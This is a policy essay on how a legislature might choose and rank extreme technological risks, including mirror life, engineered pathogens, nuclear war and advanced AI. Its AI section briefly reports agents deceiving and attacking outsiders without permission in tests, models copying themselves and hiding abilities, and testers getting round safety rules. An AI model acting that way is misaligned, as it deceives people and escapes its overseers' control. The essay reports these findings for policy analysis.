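# Extreme technological risks: which ones a legislature should monitor, and how to rank them against present harms

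## What counts as an extreme technological risk, and what a legislature can do about one

An extreme technological risk arises from a technology or its misuse and is unlikely to materialise in any given year, but could kill very large numbers of people or do lasting damage to civilisation. The usual examples are engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, cyber attacks on essential systems and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers at the University of Cambridge studied such risks from 2015 to 2018 in *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, a project funded by a Templeton World Charity Foundation grant of about $2.7 million.

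A legislative committee that wants to take such risks seriously has to find time for them. Most of its time goes to present harms, meaning damage that a technology is already doing or will very probably do within a few years. This is understandable, because present harms have victims. People who have lost their savings to an online fraud write to their representative, talk to reporters and vote, while a pandemic that hasn't happened has no victims to press for action. The Cambridge political scientist David Runciman, speaking at Westminster in 2018, thought the difficulty was inherent in democracy, which gives "power and influence to people who are alive now", most of whom would rather have benefits now than later (Hanton, *New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations*).

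A committee also makes a mistake if it neglects people who are being hurt now for the sake of an event that may never come. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who edited an early academic volume on global catastrophes, warned that it would be perverse if studying possible catastrophes drew attention away from the ones already under way.

### How bad is extreme?

There is no agreed threshold for extreme risk, but the US Congress set one in law with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, whose definitions are now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. The act defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Global catastrophic risk covers events grave enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. The examples Congress gave are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid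 and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and "intentional or accidental" threats from emerging technologies.

The Act also has a looser definition, of "global catastrophic and existential threats". A threat qualifies if it may cause either significant harm to human civilisation or the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure. On a literal reading, a cyber attack that wrecked only the American power grid would qualify.

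Many scholars define existential risk more broadly than Congress did. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which the research organisation RAND carried out for the US government under the Act, traces the academic usage to Bostrom, who included any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. The philosopher Toby Ord uses a similar definition. For both, a totalitarian regime that permanently controlled the whole world would be an existential catastrophe, even with billions of people still alive. Under the Act it would be a global catastrophe at most. Definitions of extinction also vary, with some researchers reserving the word for a population of zero and others applying it once fewer than 5,000 people are left.

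Global catastrophes are further down the scale. *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reports that key works define them as the loss of a tenth of humanity or, on lower thresholds, more than 10 million deaths. A tenth of the current population of about 8 billion is 800 million, eighty times the lower threshold. A paper for the United Nations disaster-risk office used 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage.

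Willis and colleagues show that the lower figure, used alone, covers too much. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 meets the threshold, as it should, but so do cancer, which kills roughly 10 million people every year, and cardiovascular disease, which kills more than 20 million. Nobody who uses the threshold seems to have those diseases in mind, so it must depend on an unstated condition that the event is new and sudden. Willis and colleagues keep the threshold as one measure among several and also ask whether an event could cause civilisation to collapse, by which they mean a fairly rapid breakdown of social and political order, generally with mass death and the disintegration of governments. That seems closer to what people are worried about, but it is much harder to apply than a death toll.

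The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a select committee report from the UK's upper chamber, sets a lower threshold still. The committee acknowledged that no single definition was generally accepted, and settled on high-impact events that would cause "widespread damage to many aspects of our society" and compromise the government's strategic objectives, whether at global, national or regional level. In their evidence to the committee, Avin and colleagues had used "extreme risks" to mean only global catastrophic and existential risks, so the committee's definition includes much smaller events than theirs.

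Arguments about whether a risk belongs on the agenda are often partly arguments about these terms. Climate change is the clearest example. Willis and colleagues put the probability of warming above 4°C at less than 1%, and say that such warming could be catastrophic. The policy scholar Roger Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, concludes from their assessment that climate change is not an existential risk, although a US defence secretary had called it one. Pielke's conclusion looks right under the statutory definition, but under Bostrom's it would need a further argument about whether the damage could be permanent. A committee would still need to assess separately whether climate change could be a global catastrophe.

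### Where the harm comes from, and how fast

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Managing extreme technological risks* separates natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, from those that come from human technology and activity. For a legislator, the two differ mostly in the kind of evidence available and in what a law could change. Geologists can find evidence of past eruptions in rock, and Willis and colleagues cite a rate of about one supereruption in 15,000 years. A legislature can't change that rate and can only prepare for the consequences. For nuclear war in this century, Willis and colleagues found probability estimates ranging from negligible to above 80%. The true probability depends on people's decisions, including those of people whom legislators can summon and regulate.

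Natural and technological risks overlap. A pandemic may start naturally, through a laboratory accident or through a deliberate release. Avin and colleagues point out that a major earthquake becomes a risk only where people have built things it can bring down, and that the Fukushima nuclear accident is usually described as a natural disaster, which hides lessons about governance and law.

Within technological risk, accident and misuse call for different laws. Safety standards and inspections work on people who want to avoid a disaster, but a legislature has to consider access to materials, equipment and knowledge to stop someone who wants to cause one. The British government's 2008 risk register contrasted natural hazards with malicious threats, which left no obvious place for a laboratory leak. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* now usefully separates malicious threats from "non-malicious"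 risks, which include both accidents and natural hazards.

AI is hard to classify even under the newer scheme. The Cambridge project's summary noted that powerful technologies might put catastrophic power into very few hands or, in the case of AI, "take it out of our hands altogether". The usual term for that possibility is loss of control, meaning that AI systems act outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain. This can happen without anyone intending it, so it is not misuse in the ordinary sense. But calling it an accident suggests a technical failure, when part of the cause may be developers who release unsafe systems because their competitors are about to. Avin and colleagues urged the Lords committee to consider this kind of competitive pressure when it assessed a technology.

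Risks differ in speed as well as cause. An acute risk is a sudden event that needs an emergency response, while a chronic risk is a continuing problem that causes damage over years. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, identifies 26 chronic risks, including the use and capability of AI and the expansion of engineering biology. Chronic risks cause harm themselves and also make acute risks more likely or more severe. For example, antibiotic resistance can worsen an outbreak of infectious disease. The Lords committee and Willis and colleagues both counted slow-building risks as extreme if they were large enough. Willis and colleagues thought that the steady integration of AI into critical infrastructure might cause smaller harms that accumulate over a long time and end in collapse.

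Because acute and slow-building risks are recorded in separate documents, a sudden disaster from a technology that is still maturing could quite easily be left out of both. In a written answer of October 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change* (2025), a minister described the acute risks in the national register as discrete events likely to occur over the next two to five years. The disaster may happen later than that, and it is too sudden to look much like a slow-building risk.

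### What a legislature can do, and what it lacks

A legislature is useful largely because it is outside the ministries. Ministries usually know more about these risks than any legislative committee, but they have to answer for their own past decisions, and one ministry can't give orders to another.

A legislature can hold hearings. The Lords committee questioned 85 witnesses over 29 sessions, ending with the responsible minister, and received 99 written submissions. The evidence came from former chief scientific advisers, insurers and military officers, among others. The committee then published findings that a ministry would be unlikely to publish about itself: that the government's risk assessment was biased against unlikely, high-impact risks, and that the government "defaults to secrecy too readily", partly because it fears criticism.

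A legislature can demand reports and impose duties. The 2022 Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to four named congressional committees every ten years, and to coordinate the underlying assessment with senior officials from across the government, including the Treasury and NASA. A department acting alone could have invited those officials to a meeting but not required them to attend. Congress can also authorise spending. After Hurricane Katrina, it authorised the Federal Emergency Management Agency's operating budget to grow by 10% a year for three years. A single member can also submit a written question, which takes little effort. The minister's answer about the two-to-five-year horizon was a reply to a written question on climate tipping points.

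A legislature's greatest power is to pass laws, but that power is unevenly spread. Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*, observe that bills from individual members of the UK Parliament are mostly campaigning devices and rarely become law. British parliamentary committees mainly make recommendations, though these can still have an effect. The Cabinet Office credits the Lords inquiry with informing its overhaul of the national risk assessment, after which it began assessing non-malicious risks over five years. The Royal Academy of Engineering was also challenging the assessment's method over the same period, so the committee can't be given all the credit for the change.

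Despite these powers, legislatures face handicaps, and secrecy is the most awkward. The UK's public register is a version of an internal assessment that the government keeps classified, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The Lords committee read an "Official-Sensitive" version and used it to check its conclusions. It left the contents out of its report and gave ministers further advice in two private conversations. Readers therefore have to trust that the document supported the committee's conclusions.

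Legislatures are also short of technical staff. A handful of officials, one of them a policy analyst, supported the whole Lords inquiry, with a professor of disaster reduction as special adviser. The RAND assessment had nineteen authors, covered six hazards and used only unclassified literature. Congress got that expertise by ordering the executive branch to find it. This is probably the realistic route for most legislatures, though it lets the executive choose who does the work.

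The British and American arrangements also differ in continuity. The Lords set up their committee in October 2020 and published its report in December 2021, and a special inquiry of that kind ends when it reports. The American reporting duty is permanent, but it requires a report only every ten years, so five House of Representatives elections take place between reports. Pielke would prefer an update every year or two.

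### How parliaments came to the subject

Legislators got the idea from universities. Martin Rees, a cosmologist, former Astronomer Royal and member of the House of Lords, published *Our Final Century* in 2003. According to the University of Cambridge, the philosopher Huw Price later introduced Rees to Jaan Tallinn, a software entrepreneur, and the three set out to establish the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), published in the annual report of the UK government's chief scientific adviser, argued that policymakers had to take account of unlikely events that could end humanity.

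Parliament's own group began as a student project at Cambridge, where Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan compared how different countries represent future generations. They recommended an All-Party Parliamentary Group, a cross-party group of members of both houses that has formal recognition but no formal powers or public funding. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER supports new APPG*, they chose this form because it would have direct access to political decision-making and stay independent of the government.

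The students created the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations in October 2017 and launched it in Parliament on 22 January 2018, with the Labour MP Daniel Zeichner as chair and, by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's count, seventeen other MPs and peers, including Rees. Its stated aims were to raise awareness of long-term issues, bring longer-term considerations into decisions, and make room for cross-party discussion of short-termism. The students' own account, quoted by the Centre, was more specific and named extreme technological risks as the focus. Rees's speech at the launch picked out biological, cyber and AI risks. At the group's inaugural meeting a few months earlier, the Cambridge researcher Simon Beard had said that AI was difficult to regulate because its true potential might stay unknown for many years, but the easiest time to influence its development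 had already come.

The group grew to 108 members by June 2021, on a budget that Brian and Hilton put at £63,500 for thirteen months, all from charitable funders. In *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, Sam Hilton, who ran the secretariat from 2019 and writes online as weeatquince (2025), counts the Lords committee on risk among the group's achievements. Hilton estimates a 67% chance that the committee, and a government review of risk assessment that followed, would not have happened without the group, though this is a participant's estimate of their own work. The retrospective also describes how fragile the arrangement was. By 2024 the secretariat was one person, and when a family emergency took her abroad, the group lost its registration and did not run events again until November 2025. Its long inquiry into long-term policymaking had still not been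 published.

The subject reached the US Congress through a committee with a budget and staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* records that Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill. Congress enacted the 2022 Act as part of that year's defence authorisation.

### The order of the task

A legislature that addresses extreme technological risks begins with a watch list, the set of risks it keeps under ongoing review whether or not it acts on them yet. Adding a risk to the list does not commit anyone to spending money.

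A legislature then needs some idea of how likely each risk is. Several involve deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on how the harm would come about. The next step is to score the risks, as many governments already do in a national risk register, a published list of serious risks with scores for the likelihood and impact of each. The UK issued its latest edition in July 2026. The scores normally describe the reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of a risk after highly unlikely versions are excluded. For extreme risks, that exclusion needs scrutiny because the highly unlikely version may be the one that matters.

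The basic tool for ranking extreme risks against present harms is expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. A technology with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people has an expected loss of 10,000 deaths a year, the same as a product that reliably kills 10,000 people every year. Whether the two deserve equal time from a committee is open to argument. The discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a future cost or benefit is reduced when compared with one today, is also open to argument. At 3%, a death fifty years from now counts for a little under a quarter of a death this year.

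After ranking the risks, a committee can decide when to act on them. It can choose warning indicators, which are observable signs that a risk is growing or drawing nearer, and attach triggers to them, which are levels fixed in advance at which a stated action must follow. The committee then has to keep monitoring the indicators through elections that will replace many of the members who drew up the list.

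## Choosing which technologies to keep under watch

Every entry on a watch list takes some of a committee's time. Suppose a committee holds 30 sessions a year and can spare six for extreme technological risks. It could give each entry on a list of six a hearing every year, but if the list had 26 entries, the number of chronic risks the UK Government has identified, each would get a hearing only about every four years, and many members would be new to the subject.

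British officials chose their 26 risks by consulting experts inside and outside government. That is a sensible way to collect candidates, but a committee also needs to be able to explain why it left something out, and six tests can help it do so.

### The tests

Experts should be able to set out a causal path from a technology to the catastrophe it might cause. They should describe each step clearly enough for other specialists to challenge it, but they don't need to show that the catastrophe is likely. Nobody can properly dismiss a scenario until someone has spelled it out. In his preface to *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), Martin Rees writes that governments need scientists' help to decide which scary scenarios "can be dismissed as science fiction".

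To meet the scale test, a technology must be capable of causing roughly 10 million deaths or lasting damage to civilisation. Without this test, the list would fill up with serious risks that ministries already plan for.

**Irreversibility.** Legislatures mostly learn from failure, tightening safety laws after the first injuries. This works tolerably well when the damage is limited, but not when the first failure is irreversible.

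One reason to monitor a technology is that it is becoming cheaper or more capable. A weapon that a thousand laboratories could build poses a different problem from one that only two governments can build. The trend in cost and capability matters more than the current level because laws passed now will still be in force in ten years.

A committee adds most by monitoring risks that nobody else is monitoring, so one criterion is that no ministry is already responsible for the risk. This needs checking, because several ministries may each be responsible for part of a risk while none is responsible for all of it.

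**Lead time** matters because laws take years to write and treaties take longer. Two people who co-wrote the warning about mirror life point out in Think Global Health that governments often act only after harm is done, as they did with the industrial chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

The path and scale tests work best as requirements, so a technology that fails either one stays off the list. The other four tests help a committee decide how much time to give each listed technology and what to do about it. If all six were requirements, nuclear weapons would be left off because whole ministries are devoted to them, and few people would take such a list seriously.

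### Engineered pathogens

Someone could alter or reconstruct a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, kills more of the people it infects or gets past existing immunity. It could then escape, or someone could release it. Natural pandemics have already shown that a pathogen can spread widely and kill many people.

There is good evidence for the earlier steps too. In 2011 two research teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. A 2018 paper described how Canadian scientists rebuilt horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA they had ordered commercially. The World Health Organization (WHO) includes the reconstruction of extinct pathogens among the risks in its guidance on the life sciences. Accidents also happen. The last person known to have died of smallpox, in 1978, caught it while working in a Birmingham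 building that housed a smallpox laboratory.

Rees notes that gene sequencing, which only reads genes, is a million times cheaper than it was twenty years ago. The cost of writing genes has also fallen, but more slowly.

Engineered pathogens comfortably pass both entry tests. The main doubt is whether anyone has both the skill and the wish to cause a pandemic. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but it failed to make an effective biological weapon in the 1990s and turned to nerve gas. AI may be making such weapons easier to develop. Responsibility is split among health, science and defence ministries, so a committee can usefully ask who is in charge.

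### Mirror life: the warning of 2024

Many molecules in living things are chiral, meaning that they come in two mirror-image forms, like hands. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, because all these components would have to reverse at once.

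The biochemist Ting Zhu traces the idea of mirror organisms to Louis Pasteur in 1860 (Zhu, 2025). In 1992, a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such organisms would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life (Ireland, *Danger in the mirror*, 2026).

For the next 25 years, the attractions of mirror life seem to have counted for more than its risks. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis promoted it as a contained system that would not affect other organisms. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Ornes reports in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that the foundation Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin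 Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in the same year to study biosecurity questions that included mirror life.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), an article published in *Science* alongside a 299-page technical report. Some of them had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves, and most had begun as sceptics.

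1. Mirror bacteria could find food. They couldn't use many of the nutrients that natural bacteria eat, but some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria can grow well on those alone.
2. Immune systems might not stop them. Immune defences recognise molecules largely by shape. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and did not reliably provoke antibodies. Bacteria regularly slip through the skin and gut, and the body normally clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply, and they would not need to be adapted to a particular host. People, animals and plants might all be vulnerable.
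3. Natural enemies might not stop them either. The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect them, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume them. Fewer deaths could make up for slower growth.
4. Nobody could reverse the spread. Drugs or resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

"Confronting risks of mirror life", a 2024 paper in Science, "cannot rule out" that mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, could cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The paper treats this outcome as plausible but does not estimate its probability.

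Adamala and colleagues also considered containment. Scientists could make mirror bacteria dependent on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but evolution or human error might defeat the safeguard, and someone could deliberately remove it. They therefore recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows the dangers are not extraordinary. They wanted no new restrictions on most work with individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may make longer-lasting drugs.

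### The objections

Some critics think that mirror bacteria would struggle to survive. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that they would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage". *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026), a preprint, models their competition with natural organisms for resources, and Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports modelling in which natural cells outcompete mirror cells. A contributor to the 2024 technical report replied on the annotation site Hypothesis that, in the preprint's own supplement, the model predicts invasion under a wide range of assumptions once it includes microbial weapons that harm natural bacteria more than mirror ones. If that account is fair, the modelling hasn't settled whether mirror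 bacteria would survive. That depends on whether their protection from enemies outweighs their poor nutrition, which nobody has measured well.

The effects of a mirror bacterium inside the body are similarly uncertain. Scientists at a British government roundtable, summarised in the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), pointed out that the mismatch that hides the bacterium from the immune system might also stop it causing disease in some of the usual ways. They were not very reassured, because it might still do harm as a cancer does, by taking up oxygen, nutrients and space.

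The immune system may be able to detect mirror molecules. Some natural bacteria have capsules containing right-handed amino acids, and *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* cites evidence that these can provoke antibodies. But according to the paper, these responses work without the help of T cells and probably could not be relied on. The claim that mirror bacteria pose an extreme risk still depends on whether immune systems would detect them. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland that this "shouldn't be hard to check" with a laboratory and funding, so it is surprising that the question remains open.

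Experts also disagree about timing. Adamala and colleagues thought the capability was probably at least a decade away, while the roundtable found some consensus on "at least decades". Zhu told Chemistry World that he supported caution but did not expect a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future (*Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts*). Church, who signed the warning, has said that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from published work, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. A committee should probably give more weight to the early end of the range, because the two main estimates date from 2024 and January 2025, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* counts AI among the things now bringing mirror life closer.

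Ellington also complained that the alarm had come too soon, like "banning the transistor because you're worried about cybercrime 30 years down the road". The comparison is a good argument against banning mirror molecules, which have real uses, but a weaker one against banning mirror organisms. Transistors had enormous benefits and people could repair most of the damage done with them, whereas mirror bacteria appear to offer little that chemists could not get by other means.

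### What official bodies have done about mirror life

Official bodies responded quickly. In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service briefed the US Congress, and the UK's chief scientific adviser chaired a roundtable. Its participants wanted international monitoring and guidelines to prevent the creation of mirror organisms that can replicate, but they opposed stopping all research. According to Ireland, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused.

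In February 2026 the WHO warned in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and had few foreseeable benefits. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, proposed a global forum to agree "red lines". In a RAND study, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) urged the United States to renounce mirror life and work with China on collective restraint.

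These documents are not fully independent of one another. The WHO's answers draw heavily on the *Science* article. Two of the twelve people at the British roundtable had signed the warning. The US National Academies held a workshop in September 2025 at the request of a non-profit whose advisory committee consists of authors of the article. Even so, workshop participants said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was missing and that experts' views varied, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

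None of the official documents is binding, and in February 2026 Ireland saw no sign of a moratorium. The scientists behind the warning know of nobody now trying to make mirror bacteria, so a ban on only that work would close no laboratory they know of. Deciding which earlier steps to restrict would be harder. Some scientists oppose building a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that makes a cell's proteins, while others want one for manufacturing drugs.

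Mirror life belongs on the list because its path to harm is specific enough to test and the harm could be immense and irreversible. The entry should read "self-replicating mirror organisms" rather than "mirror biology", to avoid frightening funders away from useful molecules. A committee could also press for the missing experiments. *Microbial Primer* suggests growing natural bacteria on mirror nutrients, which would indicate how mirror bacteria might cope with natural nutrients without anyone having to build a mirror organism.

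### Nuclear weapons, cyber attack and solar geoengineering

Nuclear weapons would kill through blast, fire and radiation, and possibly through famine, if soot from burning cities rose high enough to block sunlight and ruin harvests. Nine states hold about 12,000 warheads, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. The direct effects are well established from the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so the main uncertainty is about the famine. The climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, but the result depends on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere. Modellers at Los Alamos National Laboratory found in 2018 that a regional war would send much less soot there than earlier studies assumed.

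Defence and foreign ministries already work on nuclear war, so a committee should look for what they leave out. One possible gap is the food supply of a country that took no part in the war.

A cyber attack on infrastructure could disable power, water or widely used software, and people would die from the loss of heating, clean water and hospital care. In 2015, attackers cut power to roughly 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours. In 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. Attackers are becoming more capable, and a UK Government scenario describes AI-designed ransomware outpacing the supply of people able to defend against it.

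These cases are evidence that cyber attacks can cause expensive disruption. To kill 10 million people, an attack would probably have to keep power or water off across a large region for months despite engineers' efforts to restore them, and nobody has shown convincingly how an attacker could do that. Cyber attacks would qualify under the infrastructure wording in the US Act but don't meet the scale test used here. Dedicated agencies already deal with them, and replacement standards exist for encryption that quantum computers might break. A committee could leave cyber attacks to those agencies and the national risk register, and treat them as a risk that could make another catastrophe worse, for example by corrupting a nuclear warning system.

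Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, most likely with particles sprayed into the stratosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo showed that this could work when it cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. The worst danger is that states might rely on spraying for decades while greenhouse gases accumulated, and then suddenly stop. The warming that spraying had masked would arrive within years, too fast for many farms and ecosystems to adapt. In a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024), Aaron Tang and Luke Kemp ask whether solar geoengineering could be a fate worse than warming.

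Nobody has deployed solar geoengineering at scale. A 2018 estimate by Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner put the cost at a little over $2 billion a year for the first fifteen years, which many governments could afford. The main doubt about the risk is whether spraying would ever stop abruptly, since other countries could take it over. An abrupt stop would probably require a separate catastrophe that disabled them all. Solar geoengineering still belongs on the watch list, because few countries have a ministry clearly in charge of it and there is time to agree rules before anyone depends on it. It needs a hearing only every few years.

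### Nanotechnology: a risk examined and downgraded

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could build copies of themselves from ordinary matter. If they escaped, they might turn the living world into more machines, an outcome that became known as "grey goo". By 2003 the idea had reached newspapers and politicians, and the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology as a whole.

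Their inquiry, which reported in July 2004, found no evidence in the scientific literature that anyone could build such a machine, and no serious effort to do so in mainstream science or industry. The scenario would easily have passed the tests of scale and irreversibility, but it failed the test of causal path because nobody could explain how the machine would gather energy and materials and copy itself.

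Mirror life has a working design in natural bacteria, which already do everything a mirror bacterium would need to do. Grey goo had no such design, though the two ideas can sound equally fantastic.

The inquiry was right to look beyond grey goo to the materials that companies were already making, since a review that only dismissed grey goo might have missed their hazards. It recommended that regulators treat chemicals in nanoparticle form as new substances, and that laboratories and factories handle them as if they were hazardous until more was known. It was especially concerned about carbon nanotubes, some of which resemble asbestos fibres. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues reported that long nanotubes caused asbestos-like damage in mice.

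### Lists that are too short or too long

Mirror life shows what can happen when a list is too short. Scientists published a warning in 1992, yet 27 years later a public funder was still paying for work towards mirror cells. No harm followed, because the science was difficult. Beard and Hobson worry more generally that existential risk researchers may focus disproportionately on technologies they want to develop themselves, such as AI and biotechnology. They also introduce research on how quite small volcanic eruptions could do global harm if they struck near vital trade routes or factories. A list of dangerous technologies can easily miss weaknesses of that kind, so a committee should also invite people outside the usual field to suggest risks.

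If the list is too long, each entry gets little attention. A loosely worded entry may also discourage valuable research, and Kalra and colleagues warn that careless official statements about mirror life could provoke the competition they are meant to prevent.

When it is unclear whether a risk belongs on the watch list, it makes sense to include it, provided that the committee is also willing to remove entries. An unnecessary entry wastes an occasional session, but leaving out a serious risk may allow irreversible harm.

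The rule for removing a technology from the watch list should be stricter than the rule for adding one. The committee should remove an entry when reviewers with no stake in the field find that it fails the path or scale test and identify exactly where it fails, and a second review about five years later confirms this. The committee should also record what would bring the risk back. For grey goo, that might be a machine that copies itself from ordinary materials outside a laboratory. Mirror life could come off the list if experiments showed that immune systems reliably clear mirror bacteria's components and that common predators can digest them.

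A committee should not remove a technology from its watch list just because several years have passed without a catastrophe. A catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year has about a 98% chance of not happening in twenty years. The committee should also keep watching a risk after a minister has taken charge of it, although it could then hold fewer hearings.

The table applies the six tests to each candidate.

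| Candidate | Causal path | Scale | Irreversible? | Cost or capability | Gap in responsibility? | Lead time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | Clear; intent and skill uncertain | Passes | Partly | Costs falling | Yes, duties scattered | Short | On the list |
| Mirror life | Specific; key steps untested | Passes, possibly the largest | Yes | Capability rising | Yes | Probably 10 years or more | On the list |
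| Nuclear weapons | Clear; size of famine disputed | Passes | Partly | Already available to nine states | Mostly no; food supply may be a gap | None for the weapons; some for treaties and food plans | On the list |
| Cyber attack on infrastructure | Clear for disruption, weak for mass death | Fails on present evidence | Mostly no | Capability rising | No | Short | Off; leave to agencies and the risk register |
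| Solar geoengineering | Stated; probably needs a second disaster | Could pass | Partly, through dependence | Already affordable for many states | Yes | Years | On the list, with occasional hearings |
| Nanotechnology ("grey goo") | Fails; no known design | Would pass | Yes, if possible | No visible progress | Not applicable | Long | Off; regulate nanoparticles separately |

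## Why advanced AI is on the list, and how strong the evidence is

Most of the technologies considered so far have one main way of causing a catastrophe, but advanced AI has several. People could use it to carry out a biological or cyber attack. AI systems could act outside human control. People could also gradually hand decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back. The evidence is much better for some of these paths than for others.

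Advanced AI here means general-purpose models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and other data and can do many kinds of task. Companies increasingly run them as agents. A person sets a goal, and the model works towards it over many steps, running programs and visiting websites without further instructions.

The widest review of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), drew on more than 100 experts. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench a bad policy, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. The report itself illustrates the problem, since it covers research published before December 2025 and some of the most important evidence is newer.

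The table sorts the main steps on each path by the best evidence for them.

| Path | Observed in the world | Shown only in tests or studies | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological attack | Developers add safeguards because they can't rule out helping novices | Models beat specialists on knowledge tests and help non-experts with some laboratory work | A novice causes a pandemic that would have been impossible without AI |
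| Help with a cyber attack | AI-assisted attacks take public services offline | Agents break into a well-defended network unaided | A failure of power or water long enough to kill millions |
| Loss of control | Agents attack and deceive outsiders without permission, during testing | Models copy themselves in simplified settings and hide abilities on request | Agents keep going despite determined efforts to stop them |
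| Gradual transfer of decisions | AI does a fast-growing share of the work in AI companies | People who rely on AI check its output less carefully | Societies can't reverse the transfer |

### Help with an attack

The main doubt about engineered pathogens was whether anyone has both the skill and the wish to cause a pandemic. AI could supply some of the skill, and it would matter most midway through the process, when someone with little training has to plan the work and find out why an experiment failed.

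The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025 after two years of testing. According to the technology department (DSIT) announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models were outperforming researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. This is weaker evidence than a demonstration that the models provide such help, and Bengio and colleagues found it hard to assess how far the difficulty of getting materials still holds people back.

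One randomised trial is a reason for caution about the knowledge tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The trial is good evidence that a model's exam performance doesn't translate directly into practical skill for the people using it, but it tested models from mid-2025, and today's are much more capable.

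Safeguards on AI models are improving but are still not secure. AISI's testers took minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules and several hours to find one for a later generation, but they found some way round every system they tested. Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't recall it if it turns out to be dangerous.

The evidence on cyber attacks is stronger. In November 2026 an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions forced some services offline, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools (WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*). The National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Better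 detection may account for some of the rise.

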